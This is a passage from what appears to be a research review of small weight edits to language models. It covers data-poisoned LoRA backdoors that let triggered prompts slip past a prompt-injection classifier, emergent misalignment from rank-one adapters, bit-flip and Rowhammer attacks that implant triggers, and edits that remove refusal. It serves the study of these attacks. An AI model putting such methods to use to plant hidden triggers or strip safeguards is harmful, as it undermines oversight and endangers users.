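*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured how much poisoned data is needed to backdoor an adapter. The adapter turned Qwen2.5-1.5B into a classifier for prompt injections, which are texts that try to override an AI system's instructions. It had rank 16 and was applied to seven matrices in every layer, for a total of about 18.5 million trained parameters, or 1.2% of the model's size.

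Lelle started with 546 clean training examples and poisoned the data by adding copies of some malicious prompts, each with a trigger in front and labelled benign. The trigger cited a particular RFC, a type of numbered document used to define internet standards. Anyone who knew the trigger could get a malicious prompt past the classifier.

With 10 or fewer poisoned examples, the backdoor did not work at all. Lelle then trained three adapters at each of several higher counts:

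| Poisoned examples added | Mean attack success rate | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 |

Clean accuracy averaged between 94.5% and 96.8% at every count in this range, so an ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish a working backdoor from a failed one.

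The wide variation around 20 poisoned examples means an attacker with so little poisoned data is partly relying on luck. Lelle attributes the variation to which prompts were poisoned. But the random seed determined the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data as well as the choice of prompts, so any of the three could be responsible.

Lelle reports that a reliable backdoor requires poisoning at least about 4% of the training data. Lelle kept the amount of clean data fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. Liu and colleagues used a smaller share, 1% to 2%. This was 200 to 400 examples for an adapter trained on about 20,000 programming examples, and 8 to 16 for one trained on about 800 mathematics problems. When asked about one company, the two models named another in 85% and 92.5% of their answers, and their programming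 and mathematics scores barely changed.

The threshold also depends on the model and the adapter's rank. In the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, five poisoned examples gave Lelle a 58% success rate, and 15 were enough for a reliable backdoor. In the smaller model, 25 examples gave 100% at ranks 16 and 32 but only 52.8% at rank 8. A backdoor can still work at a lower rank, since the rank-one edit in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* worked on every triggered review. Lelle's adapters all trained for at most 200 steps, and the lower-rank ones may have needed more steps or other settings.

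### Triggers that spread to similar text

A trained adapter may not respond to exactly the trigger its maker had in mind. Lelle tested 42 different openings on the adapters and found that the backdoor had spread to other RFCs:

| Text placed before the prompt | Success with 20 poisoned examples | Success with 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 53% | 100% |
| Other RFCs, cited in the same way | 26% | 96% |
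| RFCs without a section number | 20% | 90% |
| Other standards, with a section number | 4% | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 1% | 3% |

The adapter had mostly learned to respond to the term "RFC" and hardly at all to the general form of a technical citation. Its response to other RFCs also grew with the amount of poisoned data. With 20 poisoned examples, other RFCs triggered the behaviour about half as often as the exact trigger did, and with 50 they did so almost as often.

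The same training data produced a different trigger in Llama-3.2-1B. That model responded to the preposition at the start of the phrase, so openings that began with this word had a success rate of 90%, compared with 5% for others. A second trigger, a longer phrase made of common words, produced a narrower backdoor in the Qwen model. It still worked after some changes of wording but not in other kinds of text. Its mean success rate was lower, at 79.4%.

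The classifier's clean accuracy did not reveal any of this leakage. Lelle's poisoned data contained no near-triggers with correct labels, so the result fits Khilar's suspicion about backdoors trained without such examples.

### Combining a backdoor with useful adapters

Few people would download an adapter that contains only a backdoor. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, the final version of the 2024 study, therefore asked whether an attacker can train a backdoor adapter once and add it to adapters that other people have made for useful tasks. Adding two adapters to the same matrix gives

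W′ = W + A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

A single adapter can hold this sum exactly if the columns of A₁ and A₂ stand side by side and the rows of B₁ and B₂ are stacked, so that the ranks add up. A cruder method adds the As and the Bs separately. This produces

(A₁ + A₂)(B₁ + B₂) = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁

and the last two terms are products that neither adapter learned. Liu and colleagues used the exact sum. Even then the backdoor may fail, because the task adapter changes the activations that reach the backdoor adapter and what later layers do with its output.

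They tested payloads of three kinds: answering harmful requests, giving negative replies and refusing ordinary requests. The table shows task scores and attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over task adapters that cover different sets of matrices:

| Method | Commonsense: score / success | Medicine: score / success | Programming: score / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task adapter without a backdoor | 87.5 / none | 65.0 / none | 43.7 / none |
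| One adapter trained on task and backdoor data | 87.4 / 99.7% | 64.9 / 99.6% | 16.9 / 100% |
| Task adapter trained further on backdoor data | 41.3 / 99.8% | 23.6 / 99.7% | 10.6 / 99.9% |
| Separately trained adapters combined | 84.8 / 95.8% | 62.7 / 98.0% | 34.9 / 99.6% |

Further training on backdoor data ruined the task adapters, while combining separate adapters kept most of their benefit. Without an adapter, the model scored only 70.4 on the commonsense tests, so the combined version would still look useful to someone who downloaded it. Training one adapter on both kinds of data worked well for two of the tasks but lost most of the programming score. *JailbreakLoRA*, a study of similar attacks, also notes that the two goals tend to interfere during training.

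The method did poorly in some settings, which the averages don't show. When the task adapter covered only two of the attention matrices, the commonsense score after combining it with the backdoor adapter was 75.9, compared with 86.9 when a single adapter learned both the task and the backdoor. The method was also less reliable on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, where the backdoor's success rate was 83.0% on the commonsense tasks and the programming score fell from 34.3 to 19.7. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences between methods mean little.

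The results in the last row of the table come from backdoor adapters that change only the feed-forward layers. When both adapters covered the same set of matrices, the average success rate on the commonsense tasks was just 55.3%, regardless of which set they covered. Liu and colleagues chose the feed-forward layers after removing parts of a backdoor adapter that covered both kinds of layer. Its success rate fell from 100% to 0% when they removed the feed-forward part and stayed at 100% when they removed other parts.

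Lelle similarly found that replacing internal activations at the down projections in the middle and later layers cut the response to the trigger from 73.3% to 3.3%. Gradient training thus tends to put a backdoor in the same matrices that ROME and BadEdit alter by design.

The payload also affects whether a backdoor survives merging. Liu and colleagues found that combining adapters that covered the same matrices often removed backdoors trained to give one fixed reply. For the refusal payload, the success rate was 7.2% with a fixed refusal and 41.5% with varied wording. Calculated edits, by contrast, work best when the payload is short and fixed.

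### One direction and a general disposition

An adapter can also change a model's general behaviour without any trigger. One case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a single rank-one adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026). They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained one rank-one adapter, with a large scaling factor, on about 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. A rank-one adapter on one of this model's down projections has 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 trained parameters.

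They then asked the model eight harmless questions and collected 50 answers to each. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Without the coherence threshold, a badly damaged model could be mistaken for a misaligned one.

The single adapter made the model misaligned on these questions, giving harmful answers even though the questions were harmless. But Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests, so the model was not clearly more willing to do what it would normally refuse.

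A rank-one adapter on one matrix can only add multiples of one fixed vector to that matrix's output. The experiment therefore shows that shifting activations along one direction, at one place in the model, can change its answers on subjects that have little in common. Later layers have to turn this shift into different words for each question. If the multiple is roughly the same for most inputs, the adapter acts much like a constant steering vector.

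Soligo, Turner and colleagues also reported, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that models trained on different harmful data develop similar directions. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took such a direction from a misaligned model and added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. About 2.8% of the second model's answers were then misaligned, compared with 1.1% when they added random directions. Removing the direction from a model trained on openly harmful advice cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

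One direction is thus enough to cause some misalignment, but about half remained after the removal. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the disposition occupies several related directions. They also detected the disposition in the base model, before any post-training. This may explain why such a small change is enough, since the adapter would only have to strengthen something the model already represents.

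### How rank affects misalignment

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks:

| Rank | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

These adapters covered every linear layer, so "rank 1" here means hundreds of rank-one updates, whereas the Turner experiment used one. Training all the weights on the same data led to misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so it uses the existing direction for general misbehaviour instead, while an adapter with more capacity can learn the skill.

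This pattern does not hold generally. Versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion weights gave at most about 2% misaligned answers at any rank. Training all the weights on bad medical advice, rather than insecure code, made about 22% of answers misaligned. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) tested ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at around rank 50. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) used adapters that changed a single layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and found generally stronger effects at rank 32 than at rank 4. Every adapter also made the model less coherent.

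Differences in measurement could explain part of the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers. The studies agree that low-rank adapters can cause broad misalignment but do not show which rank causes the most.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained adapters on twelve combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. The resulting misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. A model trained to give bad advice might therefore seem much safer to somebody who tested it only on summaries.

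The models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions without a trigger, so none of this behaviour was covert in the sense used here. If 10.4% of answers were misaligned, a tester who read 50 independent answers would have a 99.6% chance of seeing at least one. Hiding such a disposition would require a further mechanism that switches it on only in certain contexts, and these experiments included no attempt to build one.

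### Training compared with calculation

Adapters need more data than closed-form edits. Lelle's reliable backdoors took about 570 training examples and the emergent-misalignment adapters took thousands, while BadEdit used 15. Adapter training also needs gradients at every step, whereas ROME and BadEdit use them only to find the desired output vector.

Training a low-rank adapter avoids the main difficulty for BadEdit, which was finding keys that represent the trigger across contexts. One of the triggers in *LoRATK* appeared at random positions in the text, and training still produced weights that responded to it.

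Training can also install behaviour for which no suitable key exists. ROME assigns one output to one key, but a general disposition has to affect answers on many subjects, each requiring different words. Yin and colleagues used the formula to calculate edits that shift an internal direction, but an editor must already know that direction to do this. Training can find it from examples of the behaviour.

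Ordinary LoRA training gives less control over side effects than ROME because it has no counterpart to the covariance matrix in ROME's formula. Only the training examples constrain which behaviour the adapter leaves unchanged. Lelle's examples did not cover other RFCs, and the backdoor spread to them.

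## Flipping single bits

A merged adapter changes millions of weights, most of them slightly. At the other extreme, an edit can flip one bit of one weight. An attack on a running computer's memory gets harder with every extra flip, so most researchers who study bit flips try to keep the number low.

### How a computer stores a weight

The bfloat16 format divides its 16 bits into one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If the exponent bits spell the whole number E and the fraction bits spell F, the weight is

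± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

The closest this format comes to 0.02 is about 0.02002, with E = 121 and F = 36. Here is what some single flips do to that weight:

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.02014 |
| Sign bit | −0.02002 |
| Exponent bit worth 1 | 0.01001 |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.32 |
| Exponent bit worth 16 | 0.0000003 |
| Top exponent bit, worth 128 | About 7 × 10³⁶ |

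Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by only 0.6%, while flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. That top bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, so this can happen to almost any weight in a typical model. The exponent bit worth 16 is 1 in every weight whose size is between about 0.00003 and 2, and flipping it divides the weight by 65,536, which effectively sets it to zero.

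Many models in use store their weights as 8-bit integers to save memory. Each weight is then a whole number q of steps of a fixed size, with

q = −128 b₇ + 64 b₆ + 32 b₅ + … + b₀

where each b is one bit. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BitHydra*, follow the common rule that one step is the layer's largest weight divided by 127. Flipping b₇ moves the weight by 128 steps, the largest jump possible, which is just over the size of the largest weight. If that is 0.5, a weight of 0.02 becomes 5 steps, and the worst flip turns it into −123 steps, or about −0.48. The change is large, but the weight cannot explode.

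### Searching for a bit

A model with 8 billion bfloat16 weights has 128 billion bits, far too many to test one by one. Most searches therefore start from gradients. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that measures how well the model does on some examples, and calculates its gradient g for each weight. If a flip changes a weight by Δw, the loss changes by roughly g × Δw.

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) rank flips by the size of this product. They consider only flips that leave the weight within the range of the other weights in its layer, because extreme weights tend to crash the program and are easy to spot. The product is a good estimate only for small changes, so they test the 100 top-ranked flips on real examples and keep the most effective one. If one flip is not enough, they recalculate the gradients and search again.

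The search avoids scoring most weights by going through each layer from the largest gradient to the smallest and stopping once even the largest allowed change could not make the top 100. In Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of weights to score from 14.8 billion to 15,569.

The choice of loss determines whether the flips destroy the model, change how it answers everyone, or install a backdoor. Researchers describe all three results by the number of flips, which makes them easy to confuse.

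### Breaking a model

One flip is often enough to break a current model. Guo and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. In bfloat16, a single flip reduced every model's accuracy to 0% on two tests. Before the flip, Qwen3-14B scored 77% on MMLU, a test with four possible answers to each question. Guessing would give about 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. In each model, they found between 8 and 53 bits, any one of which could push the MMLU score below chance when flipped.

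Eight-bit weights were a little harder to break. When Guo and colleagues flipped bits only in those weights, 3 of 14 tests took three to seven flips. But 8-bit models usually keep some small sets of weights in a floating-point format, and when the search included these, one flip was always enough.

These figures come from a search for the worst possible bit. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the top 64 candidates from each of five search methods, flipping them one at a time in 8-bit weights. In Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits from one method cut accuracy by at least half. The same method's 64 bits had almost no effect on Gemma-2-2B, where only 3 of the 320 candidates from all five methods did that much damage. Gemma was also the hardest family to break with flips in 8-bit weights in *SBFA*, although the two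 studies used different versions of Gemma.

Wang and colleagues also found that measuring accuracy can miss a flip's effect. In Llama-2-7B, at least 14 flips lowered accuracy by less than a tenth but made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions. The researchers also flipped the same bit positions in models that combine Llama-2 or Mistral with an image encoder, and many of the flips that had harmed the language model harmed these models too.

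Some models depend heavily on a single "super weight", whose loss ruins the output. Yu and others identified such weights in 2025 by tracing unusually large activations back to the weight responsible. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms the effect in two sizes of OLMo, an open model. In two other models, setting the largest weights to zero had no effect, so a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Those models may still have a super weight among their smaller weights. The experiments delete a whole weight, but flipping the right exponent bit does nearly the same thing.

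### Changing every answer

A few flips can also change how a model behaves on all inputs while leaving it able to write. With an attack called BitHydra, Yan and colleagues made models unable to end their answers. A model ends its answer by producing a special end token, whose score comes from one row of the final matrix. BitHydra lowers that score by flipping bits only in that row.

The other tokens keep their scores. If tokens i and j have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the ratio of their probabilities is

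P(i) / P(j) = e^(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The end token's score does not appear in this ratio, so at any given point in a text, the flips cannot change how the model ranks the other tokens.

In Llama-3-8B, flipping one bit made the output run to the limit of 2,048 tokens on all 100 test prompts, compared with an average of 260 tokens before. Across ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights, one to four flips had this effect on 90% to 100% of prompts. Random sampling weakened the effect in some models. At the most random setting tested, the share of prompts affected in Llama-3-8B fell to 71%.

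The unchanged ranking keeps an answer intact only up to the point where it would normally have ended. After that, the models repeated themselves or wrote one farewell after another, and some revealed hidden instructions. Yan and colleagues measured side effects through readability and grammar, which changed only modestly but are weak evidence of whether the answers were still correct. Every user gets the overlong answers, so this behaviour is hardly hidden.

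*PrisonBreak*, by Coalson and others, reports that flipping 5 to 25 bits can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) claim that a single flip can turn a model malicious, producing harmful content in 91.2% of samples. But those flips also cut the models' average accuracy to 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips. With so much damage, it is hard to tell whether a model has become malicious or has broken down generally.

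### Implanting a triggered behaviour

A backdoor is harder to build from bit flips. Suppose a flip changes the weight in row i and column j of a matrix by δ. For an input vector x, output i then changes by δxⱼ, and the other outputs stay the same. This is a rank-one update whose row vector r has only one nonzero entry. ROME can fit r to a trigger, but the effect of a single flip depends only on what already activates input j. The attacker therefore has to design a trigger that activates input j, or use more flips to build a detector for the trigger.

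In *TBT*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) picked neurons with a strong influence on one class in an image classifier, then calculated a trigger patch, covering about a tenth of the image, that made these neurons fire strongly. They then flipped bits in the last layer to strengthen the link between the neurons and the class. With 84 flips, the backdoor worked on 92% of images, but clean accuracy fell by almost 10 percentage points. With 413 flips, it worked about as often, and clean accuracy fell by less than 3 points.

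A patch designed in this way can also fool an unmodified network. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ROBBIN* that their patch alone sent 49% or 62% of images to the chosen class, depending on the number format. The success rates of such attacks therefore overstate the effect of the flips.

OneFlip, a 2025 method by Li and others, can implant hidden behaviour in an image classifier with 32-bit weights by flipping only one bit. The result depends heavily on the hardware, because trying to flip one bit in real memory usually flips others as well.

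Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, changed language models' answers to two set questions, about the first president of the United States and the highest mountain in the world. The question itself is the trigger, as in the single-neuron edits of Sutton and colleagues. The search penalises flips that lower the model's performance on unrelated text, and in the main experiments it covers only the final matrix. The method needed 3 or 4 flips in Qwen3-8B, 7 in a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model and 13 or 14 in Llama-3.1-8B.

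Plausible wrong answers needed far fewer flips than unrelated ones. Making Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison, a later president, took 1 flip, while making it give an unrelated Japanese first name took 8. To change both answers, the search needed 4 flips for plausible names and 32 for unrelated ones. The model with 4 flips scored 81% on the GSM8K mathematics test, and the one with 32 scored 60%.

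That comparison suggests that the larger edit did substantial damage, but Guo and colleagues do not give scores for the unmodified models, so it is unclear how much damage the smaller edit did. Fewer flips did not always do less harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 4 flips found by searching all layers reduced the GSM8K score to zero, while the 13 found by searching the final matrix left it at 65%. Two questions are also too few to show how often such an attack would work in general.

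*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a conventional backdoor. It targeted OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In simulated household tasks, the attack was meant to make the robot fail whenever a red mug was in view and work normally otherwise.

The method turns one existing neuron into a detector by flipping 60 bits in its incoming weights, so that it fires on parts of the image that show the mug and stays nearly inactive elsewhere. Up to eight more flips, all in a single weight, magnify the neuron's effect on the next layer. With 30 flips for the detector instead of 60, OpenVLA-OFT still failed more than 90% of the time when the mug was present, but it also failed more often when other objects were present.

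With all 68 flips, the attack's success rate was between 90% and 100% across both models and four sets of tasks. The robot's success on ordinary tasks fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, and by up to 6 in scenes with other added objects. Flipping 68 random bits instead made OpenVLA-OFT fail every task, so these results depend on choosing the right bits. Objects similar to the trigger sometimes caused failures too. With an orange mug in view, the robot completed only 65% to 83% of its tasks, compared with more than 90% for green, blue or yellow mugs. Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific, because almost any large disturbance will cause failure.

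| Method | Model | Flips | Attack success | Cost on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | ResNet-18 | 84 | 91.9% | Accuracy from 91.9% to 82.3% |
| TBT | ResNet-18 | 413 | 93.2% | Accuracy from 91.9% to 89.1% |
| OneFlip, on two real memory modules | ResNet-20 | 1, plus unwanted flips | 83.2% and 66.7% | Accuracy from 90.2% to 77.7% and 64.2% |
| TFL | Three language models | 3 to 14 | Both set answers changed | Unclear |
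| FlipVLA | Two robot-control models | 68 | 90.2% to 100% | At most 1.5 points |

### What a memory fault can reach

These methods often assume that an attacker can flip any bit, but computer memory does not allow that. Memory holds each bit as an electric charge. In a technique called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory over and over, which can drain charge from the neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. The attacker only needs to run a program on the same machine as the model, for example as another customer of a cloud provider. Memory makers have added protections, but researchers have found ways around them, even in recent DDR5 memory.

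In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) describe their attack as the first to backdoor a classifier with Rowhammer on actual hardware. They consider many earlier simulations unrealistic given the hardware's limits. Only about 0.05% of memory cells can flip, according to a figure Roy and colleagues take from this paper. Small manufacturing differences determine which cells can flip, so every module has its own pattern.

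Computers handle memory in pages of 32,768 bits. If 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, an average page has about 16 of them. Each usually flips in only one direction, so the chance that a page has a suitable cell at a given position is about 1 in 4,000. The attacker can look for a page that fits and try to get the weights placed there. But if the attack needs to flip two particular bits on the same page, and vulnerable cells occur independently, only about 1 page in 16 million would work, and an 8-gigabyte module has only about 2 million pages. Tol and colleagues therefore designed their attack to need at most one flip per page.

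Hammering a page also flips vulnerable cells that the attacker did not target. Roy and colleagues repeated Tol's attack on VGG-16, a larger image classifier, hammering 112 pages of one module and flipping 3,409 bits. Unwanted flips were an even bigger problem for OneFlip because it uses 32-bit weights, in which a single exponent flip can do great harm. OneFlip worked well in ResNet-20 on the module with the fewest vulnerable cells, but in VGG-16 it reduced clean accuracy from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%, depending on the module.

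ROBBIN instead first maps which cells of a memory module flip reliably, then looks for a placement of the weights in which all the resulting flips together produce the backdoor. On three modules, the success rate was about 90% and clean accuracy stayed above 83%, a loss of up to about 8 points. The 8-bit versions of the attack flipped between 70 and 434 bits. On real memory, an attack with dozens or hundreds of expected flips was thus more dependable than one designed around a single flip. Roy and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear how well this works on language models.

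Flips in memory leave the saved checkpoint untouched, and reloading the model from disk removes them.

### Writing to the file instead

Somebody who can rewrite the checkpoint file has none of these problems. They can set any bit of any weight to 0 or 1 without unwanted flips, and saving a file with 100,000 changed bits is as easy as saving one with a single changed bit. Rewriting the neuron in Llama-3.2-1B could flip up to 98,304 bits, more than 1,400 times as many as FlipVLA needs.

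Keeping the number of flips low takes extra work. BitHydra's search takes about two hours per flip, and TFL's takes seven to eight minutes. BadEdit changed about 31 million weights in GPT-2 XL in two minutes. The models, goals and computers differ, so these times are only roughly comparable. Still, the number of bits is a poor measure of how hard an edit is for somebody with write access, because a suitable edit is easier to find when more bits can be changed.

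## Why some behaviours need less change than others

One rank-one adapter can make a model give misaligned answers on many subjects, whereas Lazarus uses a separate neuron for every token of a fixed payload. The best explanation for the results so far is that behaviours differ in how much new information the weights have to store. A very small change can switch on something a model already represents, but adding content the model lacks takes capacity in proportion to the information in that content.

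*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. The program can be far shorter if it is allowed to use a trained model, and the difference in length measures how much information the model already contains about the task. Nobody can calculate the true minimum length, so the paper's experiments give only upper limits.

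The pretrained models tested scored at most 29.6% on GSM8K, but a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the 32-billion-weight Olmo3 to 72.2%. However, the shortest programs were mostly compressed prompts, and the longest always stored adapter weights. The result therefore shows how little information a change in behaviour can require, but not how few weights need to change to produce it.

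Post-training lowers the requirement further. Straight after pretraining, the 7-billion-weight Olmo3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly changed the score. Some of this drop may have occurred because the post-training data included the GSM8K training problems.

### The refusal direction

Refusal of harmful requests is the best-studied behaviour that a small edit can switch on or off. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. At every layer and at several token positions, they subtracted the average residual-stream vector for the harmless instructions from the average for the harmful ones. They then kept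 the difference vector that worked best on other prompts.

Let r be this difference scaled to length 1. Removing it from every residual-stream vector x gives

x′ = x − (r · x) r

and the models then answered many harmful requests that they would otherwise have refused. Adding the unscaled difference had the opposite effect. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

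The removal also works as a permanent edit to each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

GPT-6 Astra applied this change throughout the model, with α = 1, to stop Qwen's loops. The change to each matrix has rank one and alters nearly every entry, but it is all specified by the vector r, which has 4,096 numbers for Llama 3 8B.

The edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, up from 7.0% before the edit. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) but only 22.6% with its default one, so other text in the context can partly offset the edit. The edit is not covert, because it changes the model's answers for every user.

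An earlier study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), gave a much larger figure for refusal. It found that about 3% of the weights in Llama-2 chat models, or roughly 200 million in the 7-billion-weight model, matter for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that the models accepted from zero to over 90%. This kind of count measures how many weights a behaviour is spread across, but an editor can sometimes change the behaviour by specifying far fewer numbers. Freezing the 3% protected refusal only against minor fine-tuning, probably because training can change the behaviour through other weights.

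Joad, Hawasly and colleagues show in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) that refusal involves more than one direction. They calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests, which included harmful requests, incomplete questions and requests for abilities the model lacks. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Even so, adding any of them made the models refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused, for example with moral objections or confusion about the question.

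Removing a direction had a less uniform effect. In 27 of 33 tests, removing a direction calculated from one set of requests turned fewer than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed pool into answers. Removing one calculated from all 11 sets turned 69.5% to 87.1% of them into answers, depending on the model. Removing a single direction can therefore prevent most refusals, but the direction has to be calculated from a broad sample of requests.

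In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one direction was enough to control the refusals of harmful requests that safety training installs. This held in both models they tested, and several different choices of that direction worked about equally well. But even five directions gave incomplete control over refusals in general, including those where the prompt tells a model to decline every request. In the smaller model, removing three or more directions also began to make the answers incoherent.

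Emergent misalignment may have a similar explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes, as Drake and Eberstadt do, that this misalignment uses directions the model already had.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Reasoning is a more surprising case, because it looks like a skill that a model would have to learn. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, improved a model's mathematics by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix to

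W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_mP_m) Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the two strongest directions in the original matrix, and the P matrices contain fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only the values v, which many matrices can share.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on difficult mathematics problems:

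| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87%. The scores in the first and last rows come from an earlier study, so differences in testing may explain part of the gaps.

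The baseline is especially unclear for GSM8K. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on GSM8K itself and report that the score rose from 76% to 91% with 13 parameters and to 95% with 120. But the untrained model scores 88.2% in the table, so the gain from 13 parameters is either 15 points or less than 4, depending on which baseline is right.

Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs to solve the problems and that training mostly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

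Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) trained TinyLoRA on ten models from four families, both by reinforcement learning and by a search that needs no gradients. The search tries a set of parameter values, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses a statistical model of the results to choose the next set. With up to four parameters, it matched or beat reinforcement learning while using about 30% of the computation. If a behaviour depends on so few parameters, someone editing the model can find the right values by trial and error.

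TinyLoRA is tiny only by the count of numbers needed to specify the edit. After merging, those 13 numbers alter weights throughout the model.

### An edit that acts as a constant

In November 2026, Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, returned to Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Astra had repaired. In thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, this model almost never reaches an answer. Syed collected correct answers that the model had given with thinking mode off and calculated which weights had the largest gradients on them. He then trained only those weights. For comparison, he trained equal numbers of weights at random positions:

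| Weights trained | Largest gradients | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0% | Not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| 139,750 | 45.5% | 43.4% |

These are MATH-500 scores with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The original model scored 15.4%, but it scored 41.0% with thinking mode off, so most of the improvement came from abilities the model already had. The same is true for GSM8K, where the largest edit raised the score from 13.6% to 56.1%, and the original model scored 55.5% with thinking mode off.

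Most of the 1,398 weights carry signals from four internal channels in the first three layers, and these channels hold almost the same value whatever the text. One has a mean of −2.69 and a standard deviation of only 0.07. If an edit changes the outgoing weights of channel c by a vector Δ_c, and the channel's average value is μ_c, the edit adds approximately

b = Σ μ_c Δ_c

to the residual stream at every position. The model has no bias terms, the adjustable constants that many networks include, so training made use of channels that were already nearly constant.

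Syed tested this by training only the outgoing weights of the four channels, which raised the score to about 45%. He then added three fixed vectors, one per layer, to the original model instead of the edit. On 96 problems, the model with the vectors scored 45.8%, the edited model 42.7% and the original 11.5%. The vectors reproduced the edit's accuracy, but the model finished its reasoning on 57 problems with the vectors and 69 with the edit.

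A constant does not explain the whole 1,398-weight edit either. Tested separately, the edit's weights in the four channels scored about 25% and its other weights scored about 33%. Syed did not test whether the other weights also act as a constant.

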